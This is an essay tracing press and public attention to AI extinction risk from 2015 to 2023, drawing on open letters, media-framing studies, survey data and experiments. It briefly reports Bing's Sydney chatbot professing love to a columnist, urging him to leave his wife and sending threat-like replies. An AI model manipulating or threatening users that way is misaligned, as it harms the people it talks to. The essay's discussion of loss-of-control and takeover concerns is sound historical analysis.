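Bostrom signed the letter, and so did Oren Etzioni, the head of an AI institute in Seattle, who dismissed fear of intelligent machines as a "Frankenstein complex". Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time *AI Magazine* reprinted it as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The signatures are strong evidence of support for safety research, but very little can be inferred from them about how many signers feared extinction.

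Bill Gates added his own warning on 28 January, when a Reddit user asked him how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be. He expected machines to take over many jobs first, which should be good if people managed it well, and a few decades later to become intelligent enough to be a concern. He said he didn't understand why some people were unconcerned. Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015) noted that he had told an interviewer a week earlier that he was not trying to stop or slow anything. Quartz headlined its article *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence is scary*, though Gates did not use the word "scary" in his answer.

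Horvitz, by then a research chief at Microsoft, had just said that he fundamentally did not expect people to lose control of AI, which led HuffPost UK to run the headline *Microsoft: 'AI Isn't A Threat'. Bill Gates: 'Yes It Is'*. The two men's views were closer than the headline suggested. Horvitz had signed the January letter, and in an article published by Microsoft he and a co-author argued that computer scientists must keep investigating loss of control even if they judge the risk very small and distant.

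### Why famous outsiders got the coverage

The *Independent* article comes close to a controlled comparison of expertise and fame. Russell had co-written the standard textbook on AI, Hawking was a cosmologist, and both signed the article. The newspaper named Hawking in the headline and used his photograph.

Most readers had to judge the argument by who believed it, as Kuran and Sunstein would expect. Political scientists use the term "elite cue" for a statement by a prominent person or institution that others take their view from. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue that acclaimed scientists have brought legitimacy and media attention to warnings about extinction, though most of the paper's examples are from 2023.

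Musk and Hawking also drew coverage because they were convenient to quote. *Popular Science* complained that a reporter in a hurry could paste in an old quotation from either man and skip the interviews. Specialists took longer to consult, and their views were harder to turn into headlines. Selman, for example, would not rule out a runaway AI but thought it was a question for "a few people" to study.

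Specialists got less coverage, but not simply because they were calmer. At a Royal Society meeting in 2015, Geoffrey Hinton, a central figure in deep learning, told Khatchadourian that less intelligent things do not have a good track record of controlling more intelligent ones. He also expected governments to use AI to terrorise people. These remarks were at least as bleak as anything Gates wrote on Reddit, but they appeared near the end of a very long magazine article. They may also have seemed less urgent because Hinton did not expect human-level AI before 2070.

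The warnings relied on outsiders, so anyone who disliked the message could point out that Musk and Hawking were not AI researchers, as *Popular Science* did repeatedly.

### Killer robots and OpenAI

In a letter presented at an AI conference in Buenos Aires on 28 July 2015, more than 1,000 researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human control. WGBH's *Researchers warn against autonomous weapons arms race* (2015) described the tone as more forceful than in January. The researchers argued that replacing soldiers with machines would reduce the owner's casualties and so make it easier to go to war. That danger comes from weapons that work as their owners intend, not from the uncontrollable machines Bostrom feared.

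Coverage tended to merge the two. The Conversation's *Open letter: we must stop killer robots before they are built* listed Musk, Hawking and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak among the signatories, and noted that all three had recently warned about AI's dangers to mankind. Even Nerlich's later survey of the press dates the weapons letter to the start of 2015 and puts it next to Hawking's line about the end of the human race.

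In December, Musk, the investor Peter Thiel and others announced OpenAI, a $1 billion non-profit that would do AI research and share its findings with everyone. The *Financial Times* article that Nerlich quotes presents it as a response to worries about existential risk, though the founders proposed to make AI safer by building more of it. The $1 billion was a hundred times Musk's January donation for safety research. Seven years later, OpenAI, the largest institution to come out of the first wave of attention, set off the second by releasing ChatGPT.

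### Objections at the time

Many researchers thought the worry was far too early. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said he didn't worry about it for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in November 2014 that people were mistaking progress on narrow tasks for progress towards a machine with intentions of its own, and that malevolent AI was not worth worrying about for a few hundred years. Etzioni told Khatchadourian that much of the disagreement was about time scale, and that nobody responsible expected anything remotely like AI within five to ten years.

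Russell answered with a story from physics. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark the next day, was irritated by it, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction while out walking. The story shows that a leading expert can be badly wrong about timing, but AI also has a long history of promised breakthroughs that never came. Bostrom's point about lead time is a better reply to Ng. A distant danger can still need work now if learning to control AI takes longer than building it. In Bostrom's own poll of AI researchers, the median estimate was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050, well before Mars could be overcrowded. Etzioni's ten years look too cautious in hindsight, since ChatGPT was released after seven.

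Selman had a more technical objection that does not depend on dates. Some problems become exponentially harder as they grow, so a machine with vastly more computing power might be only slightly better at solving them. This is an argument against an intelligence explosion, but a weaker one against Bostrom's other route, in which ordinary progress passes the human level without anyone noticing how close it was.

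Other critics questioned the motives behind the warnings. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier thought the debate was really about religion, and that people were using an end-of-days story to cope with the human condition. In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists" about AI, including Musk and Hawking. The Luddite label fits badly, because Musk was investing in AI, Gates didn't want to slow it down, and Bostrom told the Royal Society that it would be tragic if machine intelligence never reached its full capacity. Neither criticism is relevant to whether the danger is real.

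### What the wave left behind

Downs expected a surge of attention to leave behind new institutions, and this one soon did. The Future of Life Institute distributed Musk's $10 million as grants, and researchers who might once have mocked the subject applied for them. Musk also gave Bostrom's institute $1.5 million for a policy unit. These sums were large for the field but much smaller than what Google had paid for DeepMind.

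The document attached to the January letter, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), also gave researchers an agenda, with examples of projects they could start straight away. Daniel Dewey of Oxford was one of its main authors, so the text that leading AI researchers were willing to endorse included ideas from the small institutes.

Most of those researchers were more interested in privacy, unemployment, weapons and driverless cars than in superintelligence. Bostrom saw some use in building ties with them, but he was dismayed. He told Khatchadourian he feared these nearer problems would "swallow up the concerns for the longer term".

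## Why did talk of AI extinction recede between 2016 and 2021?

Bostrom's fear that near-term problems would crowd out long-term ones partly came true. Over the next six years, journalists wrote far more about AI than they had in 2015, and human extinction seems to have become a smaller part of their coverage. But the topic never disappeared, and the evidence for a decline is weaker than one might expect.

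### What fell?

The number of articles about AI and extinction probably rose during the supposed lull. Nerlich's count began to rise around 2017, or after 2018 if the caption of her graph is right. Any decline was in extinction's share of the AI debate.

The best evidence of such a decline comes from *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), which searched 7.9 million articles that 325 American news sources published between 2012 and 2020. It found 125,567 that mentioned AI, then searched those for phrases typical of four frames, or ways of presenting the subject.

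| Frame | Uses, 2012–2020 | Uses in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 | Year its share peaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% | 2015 |
| Economic Gold Rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% | 2018 |
| World Without Work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% | 2015 |
| Killer Robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% | 2015 |

In 2015 the Killer Robots frame was almost as common as the Competition frame, but by 2020 it was the least common of the four frames. Journalists still used it 96 times that year, compared with an average of 53 times a year over the period, so much of the fall in its share comes from the growth of other writing about AI.

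There are two problems with treating this as a measure of extinction talk. First, the search terms for Killer Robots included "existential risk" and "threat to humanity", but most of them concerned weapons, and the peak came in the year of the open letter against autonomous weapons. Second, the collection includes many corporate press releases, which seldom discuss human extinction. PR Newswire, which distributes such releases, supplied more than twice as many of the framed articles as the *New York Times*.

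Coverage in ordinary newspapers followed a different pattern. For *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019), coders read 399 articles published in five US papers between January 2009 and September 2018. The share of articles that dealt with AI as a threat was highest in 2018. "Threat" may cover more than extinction, and the articles that mentioned a threat to human existence were vaguer than those about lost jobs or privacy. Still, if attention to the subject had fallen steeply after a peak in 2015, that share would probably not have reached its highest level three years later.

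There was also little talk of AI extinction to begin with. The Conversation's *How apocalypse became a secular as well as religious idea* describes a collection of 9,380 articles from three US newspapers that used the word "apocalypse" or "apocalyptic" in connection with nuclear war, disease, climate change or AI. AI was practically absent from these articles through 2015, the year after Musk and Hawking made their most famous remarks.

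Extinction probably became a smaller share of the fast-growing coverage of AI, but there is little reason to think that journalists wrote about it less often.

### Present harms

In May 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would commit another crime. ProPublica reported that in one Florida county the program wrongly flagged black defendants as likely reoffenders at almost twice the rate of white defendants. The developer disputed the analysis.

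Two bigger stories broke in March 2018. Newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users, and a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Arizona. In Chuan and colleagues' sample, the share of AI articles that touched on ethics rose from 8.1% (about 10 articles) in 2017 to 26.8% (38 articles) in 2018. The timing fits these two stories, but the coders did not record which events the articles were about.

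By 2020, AI's present harms were regularly in the news. The Stanford AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) sorted 3,047 of that year's articles on AI ethics into themes, and a fifth of them were about facial recognition. Google's dismissal of the ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models, accounted for 3.5% of the articles even though it happened in December. Extinction was not among the themes. This is limited evidence that talk of it had receded, because the search relied on words such as "fairness" and "privacy", though it also included "human control".

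Unlike stories about extinction, these had victims, documents that a reporter could check, and a company or court that could be asked to explain itself. They also drew in some of the people who worried about extinction. In February 2018, staff from OpenAI, Bostrom's institute and the Cambridge centre contributed to a report on the malicious use of AI, which dealt with physical, digital and political attacks over the next ten years.

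Some researchers came to see "AI safety" and "AI ethics" as rivals. *Diary of a Doomer*, a machine-learning researcher's memoir, traces the rift to about 2016, when more people in the field began to call superintelligence a distraction.

In the newspaper sample, however, coverage of ethics and threat both rose in 2018, so present harms did not simply push extinction out. Business took up a much larger share of the space. If extinction lost its share to other topics, it lost more to product launches than to biased algorithms. The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* covers eight months of reporting in six British outlets in 2018. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new products, announcements and initiatives, including running shoes and sex robots. A third relied on industry sources, almost twice as many as relied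 on academics.

### Elections and Covid-19

Political news may have kept extinction off some front pages as the first wave ended, since Britain's referendum on leaving the European Union and Donald Trump's election both took place in 2016. Hilgartner and Bosk's idea of limited carrying capacity would predict something like this. But politics did not crowd out AI in general, because newspapers published a rapidly growing number of AI articles in the same years.

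Covid-19 is a better candidate because it competed with AI for attention as a danger to everyone. In the newspapers that The Conversation describes, almost three times as many articles linked disease to the apocalypse in 2020–2023 as in all of the 2010s. The pandemic also began just before OpenAI announced its language model GPT-3 in mid-2020. A participant in *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared*, a 2023 forum discussion among people who worried about advanced AI, recalled that GPT-3 had taken most people by surprise while they were distracted and disoriented.

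Companies were less distracted by the pandemic. In a McKinsey survey cited in the Stanford AI Index, half of respondents said the pandemic had not affected their investment in AI, and 27% said they had increased it. So Covid probably delayed public interest in language models by some months, but it did not start the decline, which began four years earlier.

### No product to try

The technology improved enormously during these years, but mostly in ways that the public could only watch. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. In October 2017 its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned the game from the rules alone. Recalling Musk's old warning about summoning a demon, a *Financial Times* columnist wrote, "Boy, can the demon play Go." Most readers couldn't use a Go program and had no reason to want one.

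In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that it said could continue almost any piece of text. It released only a small version at first because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers accused the company of hyping its own product.

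GPT-2's staged release got wide coverage, but the stated danger was misuse by people, not loss of control. The model was also not very impressive to play with. A co-founder of AI Impacts recalls in *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies* that someone asked GPT-2 to name their shared house, and it proposed "World peace: tigers and humans". The household found it useless and rather magical. It made the danger feel more tangible to people who had worried about AI for years.

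GPT-3 was much more capable, but until November 2021 developers had to join a waiting list to use it. OpenAI remained obscure. Stewart found that from OpenAI's founding in December 2015 until ChatGPT's release, Americans usually searched for OpenAI less than for Blockbuster Video, a chain of shops that closed in 2014.

News coverage after ChatGPT's release is the best evidence for this explanation. The news timeline in Making Science Public's *AI safety* (2024) shows coverage of that phrase surging shortly after the release. According to *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), language that expresses a warning became up to three times as common in AI articles. Language about danger of any kind rose only from 37.7% of articles to 44.8%, so journalists were already describing AI's dangers before the release, more often than they were warning about them.

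The weakness of this explanation is that the public had no such product in 2014 either, and the first wave happened anyway.

### Repeated warnings

Musk told a meeting of US governors in July 2017 that AI was "a fundamental existential risk" for civilisation, and asked them to regulate it before something went wrong. He had said nearly the same thing at MIT three years earlier. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, then called talk of doomsday "pretty irresponsible" in a live video, and Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited. For reporters, the quarrel between two billionaires was newer than the warning and easier to write about.

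In August, Musk and 115 other specialists from 26 countries asked for a ban on autonomous weapons, two years after the first letter on the subject. The *Guardian* article that Nerlich quotes noted that Musk had "repeatedly warned" about AI and that many people thought the danger was distant. Hawking, the other famous figure of the first wave, died in March 2018.

This looks like the saturation that Hilgartner and Bosk describe. But Musk himself was still newsworthy. The Reuters Institute found his name in 12% of British articles about AI in 2018, though some of these may have been about his companies.

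New evidence could also still attract attention. In 2016 AI Impacts led a survey of AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 5% chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The resulting paper, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, was the 16th most discussed of 2017 on Altmetric, which tracks online mentions of research. Judging by the title, many readers probably came for the forecasts about their jobs. Even so, the paper's success makes it hard to believe the public was simply sick of the subject. Journalists seem instead to have tired of hearing the same warning from the same people.

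### Why advocates avoided publicity

The organisations that had developed the case for extinction risk did little to put it before a mass audience. Some of their reasons are on record from the time. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, has supplied much of the money and staff for AI safety. In *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, Vaughan (2017), of the Centre for Effective Altruism, argued that the movement should prefer the ways of spreading ideas that preserve the most nuance. The centre was therefore sceptical of the mass media, which is understandable after the headlines about the January 2015 letter.

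A second reason was that publicity is hard to undo. *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (2017) says that a movement might regret steps such as growing large or becoming openly political, and recommends delaying such steps when the future is very uncertain. Both essays are about effective altruism in general, so they are only indirect evidence of what people thought about AI.

Participants in the 2023 forum discussion gave more specific reasons. One had expected AI alignment to become mainstream and the debate to get worse. They saw no good way to improve it and went to work at an AI company, partly to advise people who made important decisions. Another said the movement's thinkers had little faith in public debate and had sometimes discouraged others from seeking a wide audience. A third pointed out that the field was tiny and ordinary people cared far more about the economy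 and health care.

These choices may look more deliberate in hindsight than they were. Another participant doubted that there had ever been a widely known discussion about preparing for public interest. *Revisiting EA's media policy* argues that effective altruists adopted their caution about the media too quickly, probably well before 2017, and without discussing the trade-offs.

Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls the result an "inside game", in which advocates took jobs in AI companies, governments and think tanks. There were exceptions, such as Robert Miles, who started a YouTube channel about AI safety in 2017, and the journalist Kelsey Piper, who began writing for the news site Vox in 2018. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field, did not put communications and policy ahead of technical research until around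 2024, when it published its communications strategy (MIRI, 2024).

The inside game cannot have done much to end the first wave, because outsiders had made most of the headlines and nothing in these essays restrained Musk. But it meant few people were working to start another.

### Which explanations fit the dates?

A good explanation has to fit a decline that began around 2016, lasted about six years and ended soon after November 2022. Covid could explain only the later part. Attention to AI's present harms could explain the beginning, but those harms were still in the news when talk of extinction returned, so they cannot have been what suppressed it. Advocates were cautious about discussing extinction throughout the decline, although some had begun to speak more openly before ChatGPT. There were too few advocates for their caution or their openness to have had much effect.

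Of the five conditions, only the lack of a product changed abruptly at the right moment, so it best explains why the lull lasted so long. The first wave most plausibly ended because its warnings stopped being new while business news about AI kept growing. The evidence for this explanation is mostly circumstantial.

### Work out of public view

The subject did much better among researchers than in the press. In 2016 the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the first AI safety workshop at a leading machine-learning conference made it more respectable. *Diary of a Doomer* describes the new attitude as polite indifference. A stranger at a conference who was told that AI might kill everyone would say "That's cool" and go on to talk about computer vision.

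In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held another conference, at Asilomar, and published 23 principles that at least 90% of the participants had supported. One was to plan for catastrophic or existential risks in proportion to their expected impact. Others dealt with privacy, shared prosperity and an arms race in autonomous weapons, so the list combined subjects that the public debate was starting to treat separately. The Stanford AI Index reports 117 documents on AI principles from 2015 to 2020. Publication by technology companies and several government agencies peaked in 2018.

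Two books gave the argument a firmer basis. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell proposed building machines that are uncertain about what people want, which would give them a reason to ask before acting and to let people switch them off. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Bostrom's institute, published *The Precipice* in March 2020, as Covid was shutting down much of the world. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the next hundred years at about one in ten, compared with one in a thousand for climate change.

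New organisations appeared too, as Downs would expect after a surge of attention. Russell founded a research centre at Berkeley in 2016, and in 2021 former OpenAI employees started Anthropic to build advanced AI with more emphasis on safety.

A few people anticipated the next wave of attention. In the forum discussion, someone from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, recalled noticing in 2022 that well-connected people were getting nervous about AI. The commenter also recalled expecting Google to see language models as a threat to its search engine within a year. Before ChatGPT was released, the commenter cut back on technical work and began writing for the public.

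## How did ChatGPT lead to a public debate about extinction in 2023?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Exactly six months later, OpenAI's chief executive and hundreds of other executives and scientists signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A newsletter that OODA Loop reposted compared the change to whiplash, because half a year earlier people had been talking about chatbots that wrote funny sea shanties.

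ChatGPT made this debate possible but did not start it alone. The public mostly treated the chatbot as a curiosity for about four months, and searches about existential risk from AI rose steeply only in the spring of 2023. By then, millions of people had used the technology. That spring, leading scientists began to warn about it in public, then AI companies did, and governments had to respond.

### Personal experience

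An early sign of how people would react to fluent chatbots came before ChatGPT, on 11 June 2022, when the *Washington Post* published *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (Tiku, 2022). The engineer, Blake Lemoine, had published his conversations with LaMDA, a Google chatbot that the public could not use, and said that it thought and felt like a human child. He told reporters that Google had put him on leave, according to *Google employee reportedly put on leave after claiming chatbot became sentient* (Prater, 2022). AI researchers widely agreed that Lemoine was wrong, according to *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'* (Kahn, 2022).

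Lemoine was talking about sentience, the capacity to feel, not about catastrophe. His readers also had to take his word for what LaMDA was like, whereas they could try ChatGPT themselves for free. By one estimate, ChatGPT had 100 million users within about two months. Much of the early discussion was about cheating at school and the chatbot's confident mistakes.

Public unease grew in February 2023, when Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney, Microsoft's internal name for it. In a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, it wrote that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Other users published replies from it that read like threats. Microsoft quickly limited the length of conversations. The published transcripts showed that one of the world's largest companies had failed to predict how its own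 product would behave, though nobody was harmed and the chatbot's messages were poor evidence that AI could kill everyone.

OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model, on 14 March. In the company's own tests, it scored in about the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam, while the model behind the original ChatGPT had scored in about the bottom tenth. People who had tried ChatGPT in December could see how much the technology had improved in a few months.

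### Expert authority

Two weeks later, the Future of Life Institute, which had published the open letter of January 2015, released a much bolder one. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write safety rules that outsiders could audit. The letter is dated 22 March but came out about a week later. By then more than 1,000 people had signed it, including Elon Musk, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, another central figure in deep learning. The total eventually passed 31,000.

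The letter never mentions extinction. It asks whether people should let machines flood the news with propaganda, automate even fulfilling jobs, replace humanity, or take control of civilisation, so it combines present harms with catastrophes. It cites the paper at the centre of Timnit Gebru's dispute with Google, but Gebru and her co-authors published a reply that called for attention to concrete, short-term risks instead.

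Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in *TIME* on 29 March that he had not signed the letter because it asked for too little. He wanted an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium, enforced if necessary by air strikes on data centres that broke it. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* reported that he thought the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present conditions was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". The argument was about twenty years old, but now a mass-market magazine would print it.

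Geoffrey Hinton had more influence because he had changed his mind. In 2015 he had not expected human-level AI before 2070. On 1 May 2023 the *New York Times* reported that he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and that part of him regretted his life's work. Metz (2023), in *'The godfather of AI' leaves Google and warns of danger ahead*, dates the change to the previous year. Hinton had thought that language models handled language less well than people do. When Google and OpenAI built much larger ones, he began to suspect that their internal processing might be better than the brain's. He also extrapolated from the progress AI had made over the previous five years.

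Unlike Musk and Hawking, Hinton was an AI researcher, and he had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on neural networks. He didn't seem to hold a grudge against Google, since he told the *Times* that the company had been a "proper steward" of the technology, according to Fortune (2023). But much of what he said concerned misuse by "bad actors", and in Metz's article a risk to humanity comes "somewhere down the line", after misinformation and lost jobs.

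That spring, nineteen current and former leaders of the field's main professional association published their own letter about AI's risks. One of them was Eric Horvitz, who had said in 2015 that he did not expect people to lose control of AI.

### Company endorsement

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May. Senator Richard Blumenthal opened the hearing by playing a speech written by ChatGPT and read by a software clone of his voice. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), Altman told the senators that government intervention would be critical, and suggested licences and tests for models above a certain level of capability. Senator Josh Hawley said Congress could not have held the hearing a year before, because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness".

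Neither Altman nor the senators mentioned extinction in their opening statements. Blumenthal's "biggest nightmare" was huge job losses. Hawley wondered whether AI would resemble the printing press or the atom bomb, and later asked whether language models could manipulate undecided voters. CBS News (2023) reported that Altman was "nervous about it".

Two weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, according to IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023). The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The last three had not signed the March letter. Yann LeCun of Meta, who had shared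 the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leaders of Meta had.

The organisers kept the statement short because people can find it hard to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks, according to its preamble, which DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quoted. The announcement on an AI safety forum, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed the hope of moving the subject "further into the overton window", the range of views people can hold in public without seeming extreme. Kuran and Sunstein's account of reputation would suggest that a list of respectable names makes it safer for others to speak.

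The wording also left less room for misleading headlines than the letter of January 2015, because even the most dramatic headline about it would be accurate. But the sentence committed its signatories to very little. It gave no probability or deadline and, unlike the March letter, included no call to stop anything, so a company could sign it and continue training models.

### Government response

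On 30 March, a day after Yudkowsky's article, the Fox News reporter Peter Doocy read its most frightening line to the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, and asked whether she agreed that it did not sound good. According to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), she laughed and told him his delivery was "quite something".

Officials soon began to take warnings about AI seriously. On 24 May the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the statement's warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" to the European Parliament, as Bareis and colleagues point out. On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to tell the government about safety tests of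 their most powerful models.

Two days later, Sunak's government opened the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and more than two dozen countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain also announced an institute to test such models. The summit was the high point of official interest that year, about two weeks before OpenAI's board briefly dismissed Altman.

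Seven months after a press secretary laughed at a question about whether AI could cause human extinction, that question was the subject of a summit. Public concern alone can't explain this, because polls found that few people thought AI was the most likely cause of extinction. Ministers were probably responding to the scientists and companies at least as much as to voters.

### Who led the debate in Sweden?

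Hinton and Altman dominated coverage in English, but the debate looked different elsewhere. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (*Setting the AI Agenda*, 2024) studied opinion pieces in Swedish newspapers before and after ChatGPT's release. They searched an archive for pieces that mentioned AI between January 2000 and 25 October 2023, found 318, and kept the 74 that were really about it. An economist, a computer scientist and a political scientist divided up the texts and recorded whether each one's core argument concerned a short-term risk (a concrete problem here and now), a long-term risk (a hypothetical scenario or a threat to humanity's existence) or no risk.

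The number of pieces jumped from January 2023. Those about short-term risks increased most, while those about long-term risks increased only modestly. Over the whole period, 31 pieces dealt with short-term risks, 11 dealt with long-term risks and 32 did not discuss risks. One of the pieces on long-term risks accused the leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette.

Academics wrote eight of the 11 long-term pieces, and people from industry helped write the other three. Politicians wrote none. (The paper's tally has small errors, such as listing 14 pieces by politicians but classifying only 12.) More surprisingly, no computer scientist wrote about long-term risk, and 13 of their 15 pieces were about short-term risks. One mathematician wrote four of the long-term pieces.

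Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that academics, rather than politicians, were leading the Swedish debate. Their counts are consistent with this, but they cover only 74 texts from a 23-year period. Each text also seems to have had only one reader, so we cannot tell how often the three readers would have disagreed. Opinion pages also show only part of what politicians do. In the US Congress, the European Parliament and the parliaments of Singapore and Switzerland, speeches about AI surged after ChatGPT's release, mostly about ethics and regulation.

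The Swedish pieces suggest that much of the new attention in 2023 went to present harms, even though people remember the year for talk of extinction.

### Did companies use extinction as promotion?

People reasonably wonder what AI companies gain by warning that their own products might kill everyone. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for the watchdog AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares these companies with cigarette makers. The tobacco industry responded to evidence of harm in the 1950s by asking for more research, and Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies responded by changing the subject to the future. In early 2023, the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, which dealt with documented problems such as discrimination and could be expensive for AI companies. In this account, talk of extinction made those problems look small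 and presented the companies as the only people who could control their creations.

Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly what executives and politicians did. None of the executives who called for a pause in March actually paused. In September, von der Leyen warned of extinction and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Kayser-Bril doesn't allege a plot and thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the message worked.

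Other facts support the suspicion. Musk set up a new AI company, xAI, in the same month he signed the letter. About a week after Altman asked Congress for regulation, he told reporters that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, though he soon took this back. Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI* called his testimony "a smart maneuver", because a company that expects regulation is better off welcoming it and helping to write it. OpenAI would also find it easier to get a licence than a small competitor would.

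The order of events is the main problem with the claim that AI companies promoted talk of extinction because it was good for business. Researchers and non-profits were worried about extinction before OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic existed, and a non-profit organised each of the 2023 statements. Unprompted mentions of AI as a cause of extinction had already risen by April, before the three chief executives signed any statement. Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence in a blog post of February 2015, when he had no AI company to promote. Meta's leaders would have had the same business reason to encourage the fear, but they called it "ridiculous".

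Kayser-Bril also overstates how new the subject was to governments. He writes that earlier official documents, such as American ones from 2016, never listed societal collapse among AI's risks. But the White House's main report on AI that year described a scenario in which superintelligent machines leave humans extinct, though it advised that such worries should have little effect on current policy.

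Some critics claim more narrowly that fear of extinction brings AI companies hype and investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT caused the investment, which then caused the fear. The paper also notes that companies have openly worried about immediate harms, which can damage their brands.

The AI Act survived, and the version that the European Parliament passed in March 2024 kept its rules on high-risk uses. It also added duties for the makers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the original 2021 proposal had not covered. If the companies meant to escape regulation by talking about extinction, it did not work very well in Europe at first. They probably did see advantages in the subject and used them, but other people had started the debate.

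### Did extinction distract from present harms?

The other common criticism was that warnings about extinction, whatever the motives behind them, distract people from present harms. In June 2023 *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply in another journal, argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. That is a good reason to discuss extinction, but it does not answer the worry about distraction, because people could be right to take a remote danger seriously and still neglect a present one as a result.

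Hilgartner and Bosk's idea of limited carrying capacity makes the worry plausible, but it doesn't predict which subject would get less coverage. Stories about extinction might displace stories about algorithmic bias, or they might displace stories about football and lead some readers to the subject of bias.

Google searches give some indication of whether the debate about extinction distracted people from AI's present harms. Of 14 search topics related to those harms, including "algorithmic bias", "AI ethics" and the names of prominent critics and their organisations, 11 attracted more interest after the spring of 2023 than between ChatGPT's release and that spring. But general interest in AI was also growing, which could hide a distraction. With that interest held constant, ten of the 14 topics had no clear relationship with searches about existential risk. Searches for the linguist Emily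 Bender, a co-author of Gebru's, and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose as searches about existential risk rose, while searches for copyright and "AI ethics" fell. These correlations are weak, and some other event could have affected both sets of searches.

Funding did not suddenly collapse either. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. Gebru's research institute also got a larger grant than before. Foundations can take many months to make a decision, so these grants don't rule out a slower decline. Biden's executive order, the most important American AI policy of the year, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous models.

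In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) describe three experiments on how people respond to news about AI. They ran the experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants from Prolific. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants were randomly assigned to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or to a control group that read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

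Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with the control group.

| Rating | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
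| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
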